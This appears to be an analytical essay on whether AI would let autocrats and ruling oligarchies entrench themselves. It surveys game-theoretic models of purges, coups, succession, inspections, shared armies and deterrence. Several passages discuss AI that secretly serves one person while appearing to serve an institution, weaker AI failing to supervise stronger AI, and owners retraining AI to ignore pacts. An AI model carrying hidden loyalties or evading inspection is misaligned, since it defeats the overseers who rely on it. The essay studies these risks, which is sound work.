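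The basic model holds weights fixed, but AI could change them quickly. The figures below use invented growth rates to illustrate how long the strongest member of the group with weights 3, 4 and 5 would take to pass 7, the combined weight of the other two, after which he could rule alone.

| How much faster his power grows than the others', per year | Time until he can rule alone |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 years |
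| 20% | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 10 months |
| 100% | 6 months |

The other two could expel him before he gets there, but 4 would then be free to expel 3. If 4 would do so immediately, 3 gains nothing by helping and may as well keep his position while he can. The fear that kept the group together would then stop its members from defending themselves.

If 4 would wait a year before turning on 3, then 3 changes his mind as the deadline approaches. Suppose the strongest member has grown 20% faster than the others for a year. The weights are now 3, 4 and 6, and in about ten months the strongest member will be able to rule alone. If 3 stays loyal, he can expect 23% of the prize for those ten months. If he helps 4 expel the leader, he gets 43% for a year. He does better to help, so the group breaks up before anyone can rule alone.

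A larger group would take longer to collapse into rule by one person. Suppose there are seven nearly equal rulers, and one grows 20% a year faster than the rest. The group stays together for almost four years, until he is twice as strong as each of the others. He and any four of them can then expel the remaining two. The five who are left are stable until he is stronger than the other four combined, which happens between seven and eight years after the start. In a group of three equals, he would be ruling alone in under four years.

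Egorov and Sonin describe a way to stop a member of a ruling group from becoming dominant without expelling him. In their model of a ruling party, whichever faction holds the leadership gains a fixed amount of power each period. The other factions can vote to replace the leader at little loss to themselves, and his faction keeps the power it has gained. They replace him before his faction is as strong as all the others combined, and they choose the next leader from the weakest faction, which will take longest to become dangerous. The factions can keep taking turns as long as holding the leadership is what makes a faction stronger. Egorov and Sonin offer the model as an explanation for the regular changes of leader in Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party and, after Mao, the Chinese Communist Party. They also note that China has since abolished term limits for its leader, so the practice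 can lapse.

Rulers with AI would find it harder to take turns if their power came from owning the best system rather than from holding an office. The leader would have to hand over his advantage, or stop adding to it, while the others could still force him to. They would also have to notice his growing power in time. The party in the model always does, because power grows in small, visible steps. If a secret breakthrough raised a ruler's power from 5 to 8, his colleagues would have no chance to act.

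### What the model assumes

This view differs most from Herd's in assuming that the power of allied rulers adds up. Under that assumption, three weaker rulers can together defeat a stronger one, and each ruler knows which alliances would protect him. But if a surprise attack could disable all the others at once, as Herd expects, even the weakest ruler might win by moving first. He would then need no accomplices to expel others, so the fear of being next could not restrain anyone.

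Secrecy weakens the result even without surprise attacks. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Svolik in which a dictator's supporters can't fully observe what he does, so he can take power at their expense and may eventually establish personal rule. Secret progress in AI would give a ruler a similar opportunity.

Expelling someone always does some damage, and the prospect of damage generally makes purges less likely. But the rulers with 3, 4 and 5 gain so much by expelling the ruler with 10 that the purge would be worthwhile unless it destroyed more than 45% of the prize. The prospect of damage can also endanger a weaker member if the damage would come mainly from fights between the strong. Two rulers who could each ruin the other would be safe from each other, and could expel the third.

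The model also assumes that the prize is fixed, so removing one member never leaves the others with less to divide. That was often untrue of past ruling groups, whose members might include the only general the army trusted. The assumption would be more accurate if the winners could seize an expelled ruler's machines and keep them running. If he could destroy his data centres before he lost them, the survivors would have less to divide and less reason to attack him.

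The group of three survives only because no two of its members can trust each other's promises. If 4 could bind himself never to turn on 3, they would expel 5. In a review of research on power-sharing, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) find that power-sharing can enforce itself even where institutions are weak, if the ruler's challengers can use force. If AI made promises enforceable, a pact among all three rulers would secure the group, but a private pact between two would destroy it.

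Losers in the basic model never come back, but Egorov and Sonin also describe a game in which they can. The winner of a fight for power decides whether to execute the loser or spare him, and a loser who survives may win the next round. Two patterns can sustain themselves. In one, rivals spare each other and alternate in office until one of them dies, so they can coexist peacefully for life without ever sharing power. In the other, every winner kills the loser, because he fears what a rival who has killed before would do if he returned. The first pattern would not work if the loser gave up his AI for good, because he could never threaten to return and the winner would have no future mercy to earn by sparing him.

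Some evidence suggests that large ruling groups can last without one member taking everything. Egorov and Sonin report research by Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, who found that African ruling coalitions were relatively large and represented ethnic groups in proportion to their size. Newson and Trebbi studied elites in sub-Saharan Africa and China and rejected the idea that the winner takes all. These findings are evidence against a simple reading of Tullock, but they don't show that fear of being next held the coalitions together. Leaders in such countries also needed the support of the groups they included, and rulers with AI might not need that support.

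Another model in the survey bears on whether a discontented oligarch would turn to the public. Each politician can compete for office within the elite, where all have an equal chance, or force an open election. In an open election, candidates outbid one another until they have promised voters all the wealth that comes with office, and the winner keeps only the satisfaction of holding office. With seven politicians, nobody forces an election if the wealth is worth more than six times the satisfaction. Egorov and Sonin suggest that this helps explain why one-party rule in Mexico gave way to competitive elections in the 1990s, when oil prices collapsed. Oligarchs whom AI had made enormously rich would have less reason than Mexico's politicians to let voters decide.

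## The view that AI removes what used to bring autocracies down

The models of Tullock and of Acemoglu and colleagues are about what rulers do to one another. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list a wider range of things that have brought governments down and ask whether AGI would leave any of them in place. They conclude that an institution run by AGI could last for millions of years. If they are right, we can learn little from the short lives of past dictatorships about how long an AI-backed one would last.

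### What they claim and how sure they are

Lock-in means that a set of goals or rulers stays in control for a very long time, with little chance of reversal. AGI makes this possible, the argument goes, because computers can store a detailed description of someone's goals, or a whole artificial mind that understands them, and can correct any errors in the copies. AI systems could then pursue those goals more faithfully than human officials, who always have some aims of their own. If copies of everything essential were spread around the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy the ruling institution, and an institution with no serious rival could prevent such an attack.

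Finnveden and colleagues make demanding assumptions. They suppose that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They also suppose that its AI systems do what their makers intend, which nobody knew how to ensure when they wrote. The same methods could preserve a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

They claim that all this is feasible and say much less about whether anyone would do it. They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure that AI systems' goals would stay fixed as the systems learned new things, though they know of no convincing reason why drift would be unavoidable. They are most confident that a government could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by halting economic growth, technology and even philosophy. They think it more likely than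 not that one could last trillions of years, unless alien civilisations interfere, and that the arguments fairly robustly justify a probability of at least 20%.

It would be hard for a regime to last a million years. The hazard rate of a ruler, ruling group or regime is the probability that it ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a regime needs an average hazard rate of about one in ten million. The combined risk from everything that could end the regime, including conflict within its elite, has to stay that low.

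The regime would not need such a low rate at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rulers could first make themselves safe for a few decades, then use that time to become safe for a few centuries, and so on. If the chance of collapse starts at 2% a year and halves every twenty years, the regime has a slightly better than even chance of never ending. So the reply that any chance of collapse will eventually bring the regime down fails if that chance keeps shrinking this fast.

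Rulers might also have a selfish reason to begin. AGI could speed up technology and politics so much that people live through decades' worth of wars and shifts of power in a few years. A ruler who only wanted to die peacefully in office might then need a far more stable government than any in the past.

### Foreign enemies and new ideas

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were so obviously richer and happier.

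A world government would have no foreign enemies to fear. Finnveden and colleagues need only show that enough of the world could create one if it wanted to, and they do not predict that it will. They point out that a world government has been technically possible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. This part of the argument does not apply to a group that rules a single country, because if several AI-backed autocracies share the world, each still has enemies abroad.

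New technologies have also changed what people believe and who gets power. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop if people eventually invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues think new technologies could have much less effect long before then, once one coalition is dominant and can make as many obedient AI systems as it likes. A new invention might give a powerless faction an advantage, but hardly one big enough to overcome that lead.

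The dominant coalition would still have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, growing into rivals, or leaving for space and returning stronger. At the extreme, it could have a separate AI watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues expect much lighter surveillance to be enough. They worry most about hacking, since a cyberattack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a divided one.

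### Guards strong enough to overthrow the ruler

Finnveden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of internal rebellion. In one, people the regime depends on, such as soldiers, launch a coup or stand aside while others do. In the other, rebels win even though the regime's supporters fight them throughout. A large enough gap in power between the regime and the rebels would prevent the second kind. The first is harder to prevent, because a ruler can't simply weaken his own soldiers.

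Guards strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to overthrow him, a problem known as the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli warned that able mercenary captains will pursue their own greatness and inept ones will ruin their employer. In Uganda, President Milton Obote came to fear General Idi Amin and demoted him, but Amin still seized power in 1971.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models a ruler who hires a general to fight an enemy. The general can stay loyal or attempt a coup. If the coup succeeds, he must still defeat the enemy to keep power.

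Suppose the general's army is three times as strong as the ruler's defences, so a coup has a 75% chance of success. Ruling is worth 100 to the general and serving is worth 40. He gets nothing if a coup fails or the enemy wins, and attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 10 whether or not it succeeds. The table shows his average payoff against two enemies, with each enemy's strength given as a multiple of the ruler's defences.

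| Enemy's strength | Army's chance of beating the enemy | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 | 27.5 |
| 9 | 25% | 10 | 8.75 |

The general betrays the ruler when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when the enemy is strong, because a throne is worth little to someone who will probably lose it to invaders. In general, he stays loyal when

T ≥ (s/c) × [s/(s + 1) − (b + c)].

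Here T is the enemy's strength and s is the army's, including the general's skill, both relative to the ruler's defences. The value of serving is b and the cost of a coup is c, both as fractions of the value of ruling. With the numbers above, the general stays loyal if the enemy's strength is at least 7.5.

A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always prevent a coup by keeping the army small, although the army may then be too weak to win the war. According to McMahon and Slantchev, coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. The ruler builds a large army to meet what he believes is a serious threat. The general discovers that the threat is small and turns the army on the ruler.

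McMahon and Slantchev assume that "every general is a would-be ruler", which in the formula means that b + c is less than 1. An obedient AI would have no wish to rule for its own sake, so serving would be worth as much to it as ruling, and b would equal 1. The formula's right-hand side would then be negative for an army of any size, so the AI would stay loyal however strong it was and however weak the enemy. It would also tell the ruler truthfully how strong the enemy was, which would remove the model's remaining cause of coups and let the ruler have as much force as he wanted.

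The model also suggests that keeping human generals would be risky for the ruler of a world government. With no foreign enemy left, an army of a given size has less reason to stay loyal. The ruler could manage with a smaller army, but he would still need some force against his own population. So world government works best as a remedy for foreign invasion if AI has already taken over the army's role.

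Soldiers can betray a ruler without trying to replace him. Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies more because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising, than because they might stage a coup. Ceaușescu's army let him fall to such an uprising. An obedient AI would follow orders to defend the ruler whatever its own prospects under the next government.

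### Loyal subordinates or able ones

Rulers have a similar problem with ministers and advisers, which Egorov and Sonin modelled in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). An able adviser is better at judging how strong the ruler's enemies are, but this also helps him judge when he would gain from betraying the ruler. A ruler may therefore prefer someone less able, whom he can trust more and pay less. Completely incompetent advisers are no use to him, though, because they waste resources on threats that don't exist.

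McMahon and Slantchev disagree. They argue that a ruler has much less reason to save money by hiring a poor general if doing so makes defeat more likely. He should instead hire the ablest general available and give him fewer troops, since in their model he pays for troops but not for talent. Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. He has been working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a theory in which the subordinate can also try to become the ruler.

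On either account, the difficulty arises because the same person has both ability and ambition. If AI could give a ruler the ability without the ambition, he would have no reason to settle for mediocre advisers or to keep good ones short of resources. He could also copy his best AI adviser as often as he liked, whereas he would have to find and test each new human adviser.

The trade-off could return in another form, though. A ruler has to know that his AI is obedient, and this may be harder to check the more capable the AI is. Finnveden and colleagues note that an AI assigned to supervise a much more capable one might not understand what the other was doing. They suggest that a dominant institution could accept less capable AI with more reliable goals and forbid everyone else to build anything better. A sole ruler could do this, but if one of several competing rulers chose less capable AI,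 he might end up with the weakest army.

### When a ruler no longer needs his supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to the seizure of power. Soldiers in established democracies rarely support a coup, partly because they expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. If military AI obeyed one person, that person would not need to persuade anyone. Even a partly automated army might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

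Davidson and colleagues also consider a leader who needs human help at first. Once he is in power, AI could do the work of everyone who helped him, including his closest allies. He could then govern entirely as he pleased, which no dictator has ever been able to do. They expect his hold on power to be more stable than any before it, and think it could last indefinitely.

An ally whom AI will soon make useless is not safe in any group unless he has AI of his own, even though the right group of three may keep a ruler safe in Acemoglu's model. An ally who foresees this has good reason to refuse to help with a coup. He may still help if he expects the coup to succeed without him and fears punishment for staying out, as Tullock's officials do.

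The period just after the coup could be especially dangerous for the new ruler. His generals still command troops but know that they won't for long. They have the same reason to strike early as ruler A in the earlier example, who attacked because his rival was about to get a much better AI. The new ruler's attempt to make himself safe could therefore lead the generals to overthrow him, unless they wait too long and lose their chance for good.

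### Death and succession

Even a dictator with perfectly obedient guards grows old, but an heir can help keep him in power until he dies. Officials who expect him to die without a successor will start looking for a new patron, and may install one before he dies. If they know who comes next and expect that person to keep rewarding them, they have less reason to desert the dictator.

But the heir gains from the ruler's death, and plotters have an obvious person to rally around. Suppose a ruler can expect to live for another five years and his heir for another thirty. If the heir waits, he gets 25 years in power. If he plots now, with a 60% chance of success and death if he fails, he gets 18 years on average, so he waits. If the ruler can expect another twenty years, waiting gives the heir only ten, and the plot looks better. The heir has even less reason to wait if he fears that the ruler will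 name somebody else.

Life extension would remove a ruler's need for an heir. It would also make any existing heir more dangerous, because the heir of a ruler who doesn't age may never inherit, so a prudent ruler would stop naming one. Life extension could also help a group of rulers by preventing natural deaths, since a single one can start a chain of expulsions in Acemoglu's model.

Experts disagree about how much ageing has mattered. Finnveden and colleagues report that Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because Sandberg measured how long individual dictators last and Caplan was explaining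 why regimes change course.

Sandberg's figure is also a poor guide to a world in which AI has already reduced the other risks to a dictator's rule. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of being overthrown and a 2% chance of dying. He lasts ten years on average, and abolishing death adds only two and a half. If obedient guards first cut the chance of overthrow to 0.5%, he lasts forty years on average, and abolishing death adds another 160.

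A ruler who couldn't avoid death might leave an AI in charge instead of an heir. 80,000 Hours described this possibility in a 2024 article on stable totalitarianism, a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or longer. The AI would control the army, the surveillance system and the cyberweapons, and would keep pursuing the ruler's goals.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each difficult decision, to keep the ruler's wishes from changing over time. Each copy would receive only the information about later events that the decision required. Several copies could get the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. A disagreement would show that something other than the ruler's wishes was affecting the answer.

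An executor of this kind would have no ambitions and nothing to gain from the ruler's early death. Assassinating the ruler would not bring anyone else to power either. After his death, autocratic control would continue with no human ruler.

If it became possible to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, a ruler might prefer to leave power to copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people care about their own happiness in particular, so each copy would care about its own, and the copies could come into conflict. This choice of executor might therefore restart the struggle for power after a dictator had defeated every rival.

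### How likely a lasting regime is

In the same 2024 article, 80,000 Hours put the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. It called the calculation highly simplified and said it was very uncertain about the numbers, which included a 5% chance that a dictator who had the technical means to entrench himself, and tried to, would succeed. The article also reports Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

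These low figures offer little support for the internal-conflict argument. 80,000 Hours gave a low estimate partly because it expected the rest of the world to resist any such attempt, and a regime that is unlikely to arise can still be very hard to remove.

### An army that obeys several people

The case that AI makes autocracy durable is strongest when one person gives the orders. If several people rule together, an AI's obedience doesn't settle what happens when they disagree.

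Finnveden and colleagues describe two kinds of internal rebellion, but neither covers a quarrel between equals who each have their own AI army. Such a ruler has power of his own, and a machine couldn't simply take over his job as it could a supporter's. His army is as dangerous to his colleagues as an ambitious general's, because it will do whatever he wants. It may be more dangerous, since human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own side.

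Finnveden and colleagues' argument about new technology has the same limit. They say that inventions stop mattering once one coalition is far ahead but could still decide a fight between coalitions of similar strength. Co-rulers might well have similar strength. Herd's fear that one owner of an AGI will invent something decisive is therefore consistent with their argument, even though he expects upheaval and they think great stability is possible.

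Suppose instead that the rulers share a single army that obeys a majority of them. The army would carry out any expulsion the majority voted for, with no risk of mutiny. A group of five would expel one member and stop, as in the version of Acemoglu's model that gives each ruler one vote. Nobody would need to plot with officers, as Khrushchev did against Beria, so only the fear of being expelled next would restrain the members.

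Finnveden and colleagues recognise that getting powerful people to agree is a much bigger obstacle than paying for stability. They suggest that AI might help by enforcing a compromise. Without something like that, quarrels among the rulers limit how long the group can last. If the rulers have a 1% chance of a ruinous fight each year, the group will last at most a century on average, no matter how loyal its guards are or how long its members live. But if one of them won the fight, obedient guards could keep him in power for far longer.

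Co-rulers who share an army also have to believe that it really is shared. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI might appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. They leave open that this could be detected, since detection methods will improve too. But inspectors might have weaker AI than the people they were checking, or too little access to the system. A sole ruler would therefore still face a form of the guardianship dilemma. He may no longer fear his generals, but he has to trust whoever built the AI and whoever inspected it.

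Among several rulers, a false suspicion could do as much harm as a real betrayal. A ruler who suspects that the shared army secretly obeys a colleague may strike first, or he may build a private force for protection, which the others could easily mistake for preparation to attack them.

Suspicion could also make rulers more careful. A ruler who orders the shared army to arrest his colleagues reveals his plan to whomever the army really serves. If he isn't sure it serves him, he may not dare give the order. This restrains him only if he has no other force to use.

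Davidson and colleagues recommend that democracies buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. An oligarchy could adopt the same precautions to protect its members from one another. The members would have to agree on how to divide the army, and then find a way to check that nobody was secretly adding to his share.

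## Whether rivals armed with AI could make agreements that hold

Rulers who divide an army between them have to rely on one another's promises. Autocrats have kept promises to their colleagues without a court to enforce them, sometimes for decades. Political scientists can explain why fairly well, but much of their explanation depends on rulers needing other people to fight for them.

### How supporters hold a leader to his word

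Someone who wants to seize power has to promise rewards to the people who will help him. After he wins, he needs them less, so he is tempted to break his promise. They can foresee this, so they have no reason to help unless something will make him keep his word. The economist Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader solves this problem by giving his supporters the means to bring him down.

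In Myerson's model, a ruler collects an income from an island, and challengers arrive at random to fight him for it. He needs captains to win these battles but not to collect the income between them. A captain will fight only if the pay he expects afterwards makes up for the cost of fighting and the chance of losing.

Whether the ruler pays his captains depends on what they can find out and how they can respond. If each captain knows only about his own pay, the ruler can cheat one of them and lose only that one's support. If the captains meet regularly at court, they learn when he has cheated any of them and can all refuse to fight for him. Even a captain's unexplained absence from court can alert the others. They have little reason to complain falsely, because a complaint ends an arrangement that pays them well.

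A court that can only refuse to fight for the ruler is weak, because he can keep everything until the next challenger arrives. A strong court can remove him immediately. In Myerson's example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each side has 30 captains. (Myerson doesn't specify the unit of time, but years fit his numbers.) The ruler must pay each captain 2.5 a year, which leaves him 15. If he discounts future income at 5% a year, ruling honestly is worth 100 to him, while cheating all the captains and keeping the full 90 until the next challenger arrives is worth 360. The threat to withdraw support therefore doesn't restrain him, but the threat of immediate removal does, because he would then get nothing.

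The captains can work this out before they join him, so a leader becomes stronger by accepting a strong court that limits his power. In the example, a leader with a weak court can't recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 16 captains, whereas a leader with a strong court can still recruit against 38.

The captains must also expect one another to act against the ruler. Each wants to support the ruler as long as he thinks the others will, so a tyrant can protect himself by making them suspicious of one another. Myerson cites Stalin as a ruler who abused his courtiers, but regards such tyrannies as exceptions, because nobody would have helped these men to power if they had known how they would be treated.

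### What a council adds

*The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) makes a similar argument about parties, legislatures and advisory councils. Dictators govern largely in secret, so allies find it hard to tell whether a dictator is keeping to an agreement. A council that meets regularly and sees what the government is doing can spot a breach sooner. It can also protect a dictator who has kept the agreement, whose allies might otherwise rebel on a false suspicion.

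But the council has no force of its own. Boix and Svolik argue that power-sharing succeeds only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and that councils fail when one man becomes too strong for that threat to work.

Gehlbach and colleagues use a two-supporter version of Myerson's model to show when a council is useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader faces two crises in a row. He is certain to survive each one if both supporters help, but has only a 70% chance if one does. Surviving both is worth 20 to him and 12 to each supporter, but helping costs a supporter 10 each time. So he must promise each supporter a bonus of at least 8, to be paid between the crises.

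If the leader pays both supporters, he keeps 4. If he cheats one, that supporter stops helping, and the leader can expect 70% of 20, minus the one bonus he still pays, which leaves 6. So he cheats, and because both supporters can foresee this, neither can trust him. With a council, both supporters would find out about the cheating and withdraw, leaving him with nothing, so he pays them both.

The council would make no difference to a weaker leader who had only a 50% chance with one supporter, because cheating would be worth 2 and he would pay both supporters anyway. Nor would it restrain a leader who had a 90% chance with one supporter, because each supporter would do better to help in the second crisis even if the leader had cheated him, and so could not credibly threaten to withdraw.

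A seat on a council is therefore worth little unless its holder also has some power. Anne Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions bind a dictator only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and leaves him less power and money to use as he likes. Granting this access is risky, because a colleague who could use his position to punish the dictator for breaking an agreement could also use it to take over.

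### When machines replace the supporters

Myerson points out that courtiers have to control whom the ruler recruits, because a ruler who could freely find new supporters would have no reason to pay the old ones. A ruler with obedient machines can build new supporters, so his colleagues would have to control his factories and chip supply.

The threat to withdraw support also loses its force if the ruler seldom has to fight. In Myerson's model, the share of income that a ruler with a weak court can credibly promise his supporters is always less than

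λ/(λ + δ),

where λ is the number of challengers he expects per year and δ is the rate at which he discounts the future. The table uses a discount rate of 5%.

| Average time between challengers | Most he can credibly promise |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% |
| 20 years | 50% |
| 100 years | 17% |
| 1,000 years | 2% |

A regime with a subdued population and no foreign enemies would be near the bottom of the table. Its members could not enforce a bargain by threatening to sit out the next battle, because there might never be one. Myerson's claim that tyrants are weak assumes that every regime eventually faces an outside challenge and needs its captains' willing help to survive it. AI could keep such challenges from arising, and it could let a ruler survive one without the captains' help.

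Rulers could still hold a colleague to an agreement if they were able to remove him immediately for cheating. To do so, they would need machines of their own or a shared army that obeyed them jointly. The old kind of bargain could therefore survive where each ruler had some force of his own.

Myerson also considers an oligarchy whose members share the income equally. They are reluctant to admit anyone new because each extra partner takes a full share. With the numbers in his example, if challengers came less than once every twenty years, oligarchs would always want a smaller group than the one they expected to fight. So as outside threats disappeared, the rulers would increasingly want fewer partners, and any agreement among them would have to hold despite that.

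### Inspecting one another's machines

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report on agreements between states, argues that whether such agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. The same is true of agreements between oligarchs, and the inspections might have to be very good.

Suppose several equally powerful rulers share everything equally, and one of them considers secretly building a weapon that would defeat the rest. If they don't notice in time, he takes everything. If they do, they expel him and he gets nothing. With n rulers, the attempt is worthwhile on average unless the chance of catching him is at least

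1 − 1/n.

To deter cheating, two rulers need a 50% chance of catching it, five need 80% and ten need 90%. Larger groups need more reliable inspections because each member has a smaller share to lose. This assumes that a ruler values the second half of the world as much as the first. If he values the second half less, inspections could be less reliable and still deter him.

Inspectors also need time to detect violations. Suppose they visit once a month, and each visit has an 80% chance of detecting a secret project that is under way. A project that takes three months has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. One that takes a month has a 20% chance, and one that takes a week has a chance of about 80%, because it will usually start and finish between visits. If AI speeds up research, it could make an inspection system that works today ineffective. Continuous monitoring would help, but rulers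 would also have to respond within days.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose a ruler cheats about once a century, and inspectors catch nine cheats in ten but wrongly accuse an honest ruler about once every twenty years. Only about 15% of accusations are then true. If the group expels everyone they accuse, it will mostly expel innocent people, and its members will come to fear inspections. If it waits for better evidence, a guilty ruler gains time to finish cheating.

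Inspections may also reveal too much. A ruler who shows his colleagues where his data centres are and how he defends them also shows them what to attack. The rulers could reduce this risk by letting an AI inspector examine everything, report only whether it had found a breach, and then erase whatever else it had learned. But they would all have to trust the inspector, and any of them might suspect that a colleague had given it a hidden loyalty.

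### An army that needs several keys

If the rulers owned a single army together, they would have fewer private forces to inspect. The army would act only when enough of them authorised it. Cryptographers already know how to divide a key among five people so that any three can use it together but no two can.

If any three of the five rulers can give the army orders, they can have the other two arrested. If all five must agree, no ruler can turn the army on a colleague, because the colleague would refuse. A veto has an advantage over an army of one's own because it protects its holder without also letting them attack colleagues.

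But a rule of unanimity lets one stubborn, sick or dead ruler keep the army from acting. If each of five rulers is out of reach one day in fifty, at least one of them is out of reach about one day in ten. A ruler could also refuse his consent during a revolt until the others promised him a larger share. The rulers would probably want an exception for emergencies, but then one of them could seize the army by creating an emergency.

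Keys determine which orders the army accepts, but they can't stop someone from copying the system, changing how it works, or building another. Every ruler would still have to watch the people or AIs that maintained the army and look for private forces elsewhere. This should be easier than inspecting five separate armies, because any private army would be a breach, whatever its size.

### AI that keeps promises for its owner

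AI's obedience makes it very useful to a sole ruler but is a handicap when several rulers negotiate. If a ruler can countermand his AI at any time, its promises are no more reliable than his own.

Some people expect AIs to be much better than humans at binding themselves. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that do. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and forgo some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but find it harder to make everyone inside the larger firm serve its interests. Dai thought that merging might suit AIs much better. Two AIs could create a third to pursue a combination of their goals, leaving no separate parties to break the agreement.

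A merger could solve the problem of shifting power between rulers. Suppose ruler A has 40% of the military power today but expects to have only 10% next year. Ruler B may promise to keep giving him 40% of the income, but A can't rely on it. If they both hand their machines over now to an AI that permanently gives A's wishes a weight of 40% and B's 60%, neither will have his own army to demand better terms with next year.

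The rivals would have to agree on a design for the new AI, build it somewhere both could watch, and transfer their forces to it a little at a time, so that neither could gain much by cheating partway through. The last step, destroying their old systems, would be the most dangerous, because a ruler who secretly kept a copy might have the only private army left.

Nobody can yet carry out such a merger. Engineers combine some AI models by averaging their learned parameters, but this doesn't produce an agent that will keep to a bargain between two owners. Dai was writing about AIs with definite goals, and human rulers would have a further difficulty. Each would have to say in advance what he wanted, perhaps for centuries, and could not change his mind without the other ruler's consent.

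Dai later argued, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), that an AI that people can shut down or change seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't accept the same control. So a safety measure that keeps an AI under human control may make it worse at cooperating with other AIs. A ruler would then have to choose between an AI that always obeyed him and one whose commitments his colleagues could believe.

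Dai also disagreed with the economist Robin Hanson about whether law would protect people from much more capable robots. Hanson thought people could live safely alongside them if the robots kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace.

Ordinary citizens of an AI-backed autocracy could lose out if their rulers could settle disputes through a shared AI, because the rulers might then never build courts that anyone else could later use. Myerson notes that English common law developed from around 1160 partly because Henry II had to assure equal treatment to former supporters of both sides in a civil war. Rights that began as guarantees for the elite later spread to more of the population.

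*Treaty-Following AI*, an article about agreements between states, proposes something less drastic than a merger. Each state's AI would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that breached a particular treaty. If this worked, a state could make credible promises about anything it did through its AI. The article lists support for coups among the actions such treaties could prohibit, including coups against incumbent governments that were not elected. A ruling group could adopt the same clause to protect its members from one another.

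The article says that treaties about advanced AI face three main obstacles: intrusive monitoring, loopholes, and the difficulty of enforcing early promises to share the benefits later. Treaty-following AI is meant to help with all three. But rulers who agreed not to build weapons would still have to decide whether a faster chip or a new medical laboratory counted as a weapon. The article suggests that AI could apply the usual rules for interpreting treaties, or that the parties could set up a special body to settle disputes. If rulers chose a special body, they would have to agree on who ran it.

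An owner might also retrain his AI to ignore the pact. His colleagues would have to confirm that he was using the AI they had approved and that he had no other. If they were wrong, the pact would leave them worse off, because his AI could strike first while theirs would refuse to.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals who can't rely on a pact might still deter one another. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. According to the summary in *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a state that tried to gain supremacy through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

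A similar threat can be part of a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes the institute's proposed international ban on superintelligence. If sanctions and other methods failed, states would have a recognised right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out the full proposal, concedes that the ban would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though fewer than the world's present course.

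Sabotage has to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Sabotage therefore needs the same early warning as an inspection system, usually without the target's cooperation, and the threat of it won't deter a ruler who hides his project well enough.

Sabotage is also a mild punishment compared with expulsion. Suppose two rulers have 50 each, and one makes a secret bid for all 100. If he would lose everything when caught, a 50% chance of being caught would deter him. If his rival only wrecks a data centre, and he keeps 40, the chance has to be above 83% to deter him. After the sabotage, he can also rebuild and try again.

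A rival considering sabotage would find it hard to know when to act, because AI usually improves gradually and the research that leads to a decisive weapon may look like any other research. Acting early may start an unnecessary war, but by the time there is proof it may be too late. Two rulers who both know this could still agree on limits, such as a maximum number of chips, but a chip limit would be useful only as long as the number of chips was a good measure of danger.

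I think the most serious problem is that the means of sabotage can also be used to attack. A ruler who could reliably disable his rival's AI projects might also be able to disable his rival's army. He would then have the first-strike advantage that makes a peaceful division impossible. Deterrence works best if each side can cripple a new project but can't prevent the other from hitting back. Nobody knows whether AI will allow that combination.

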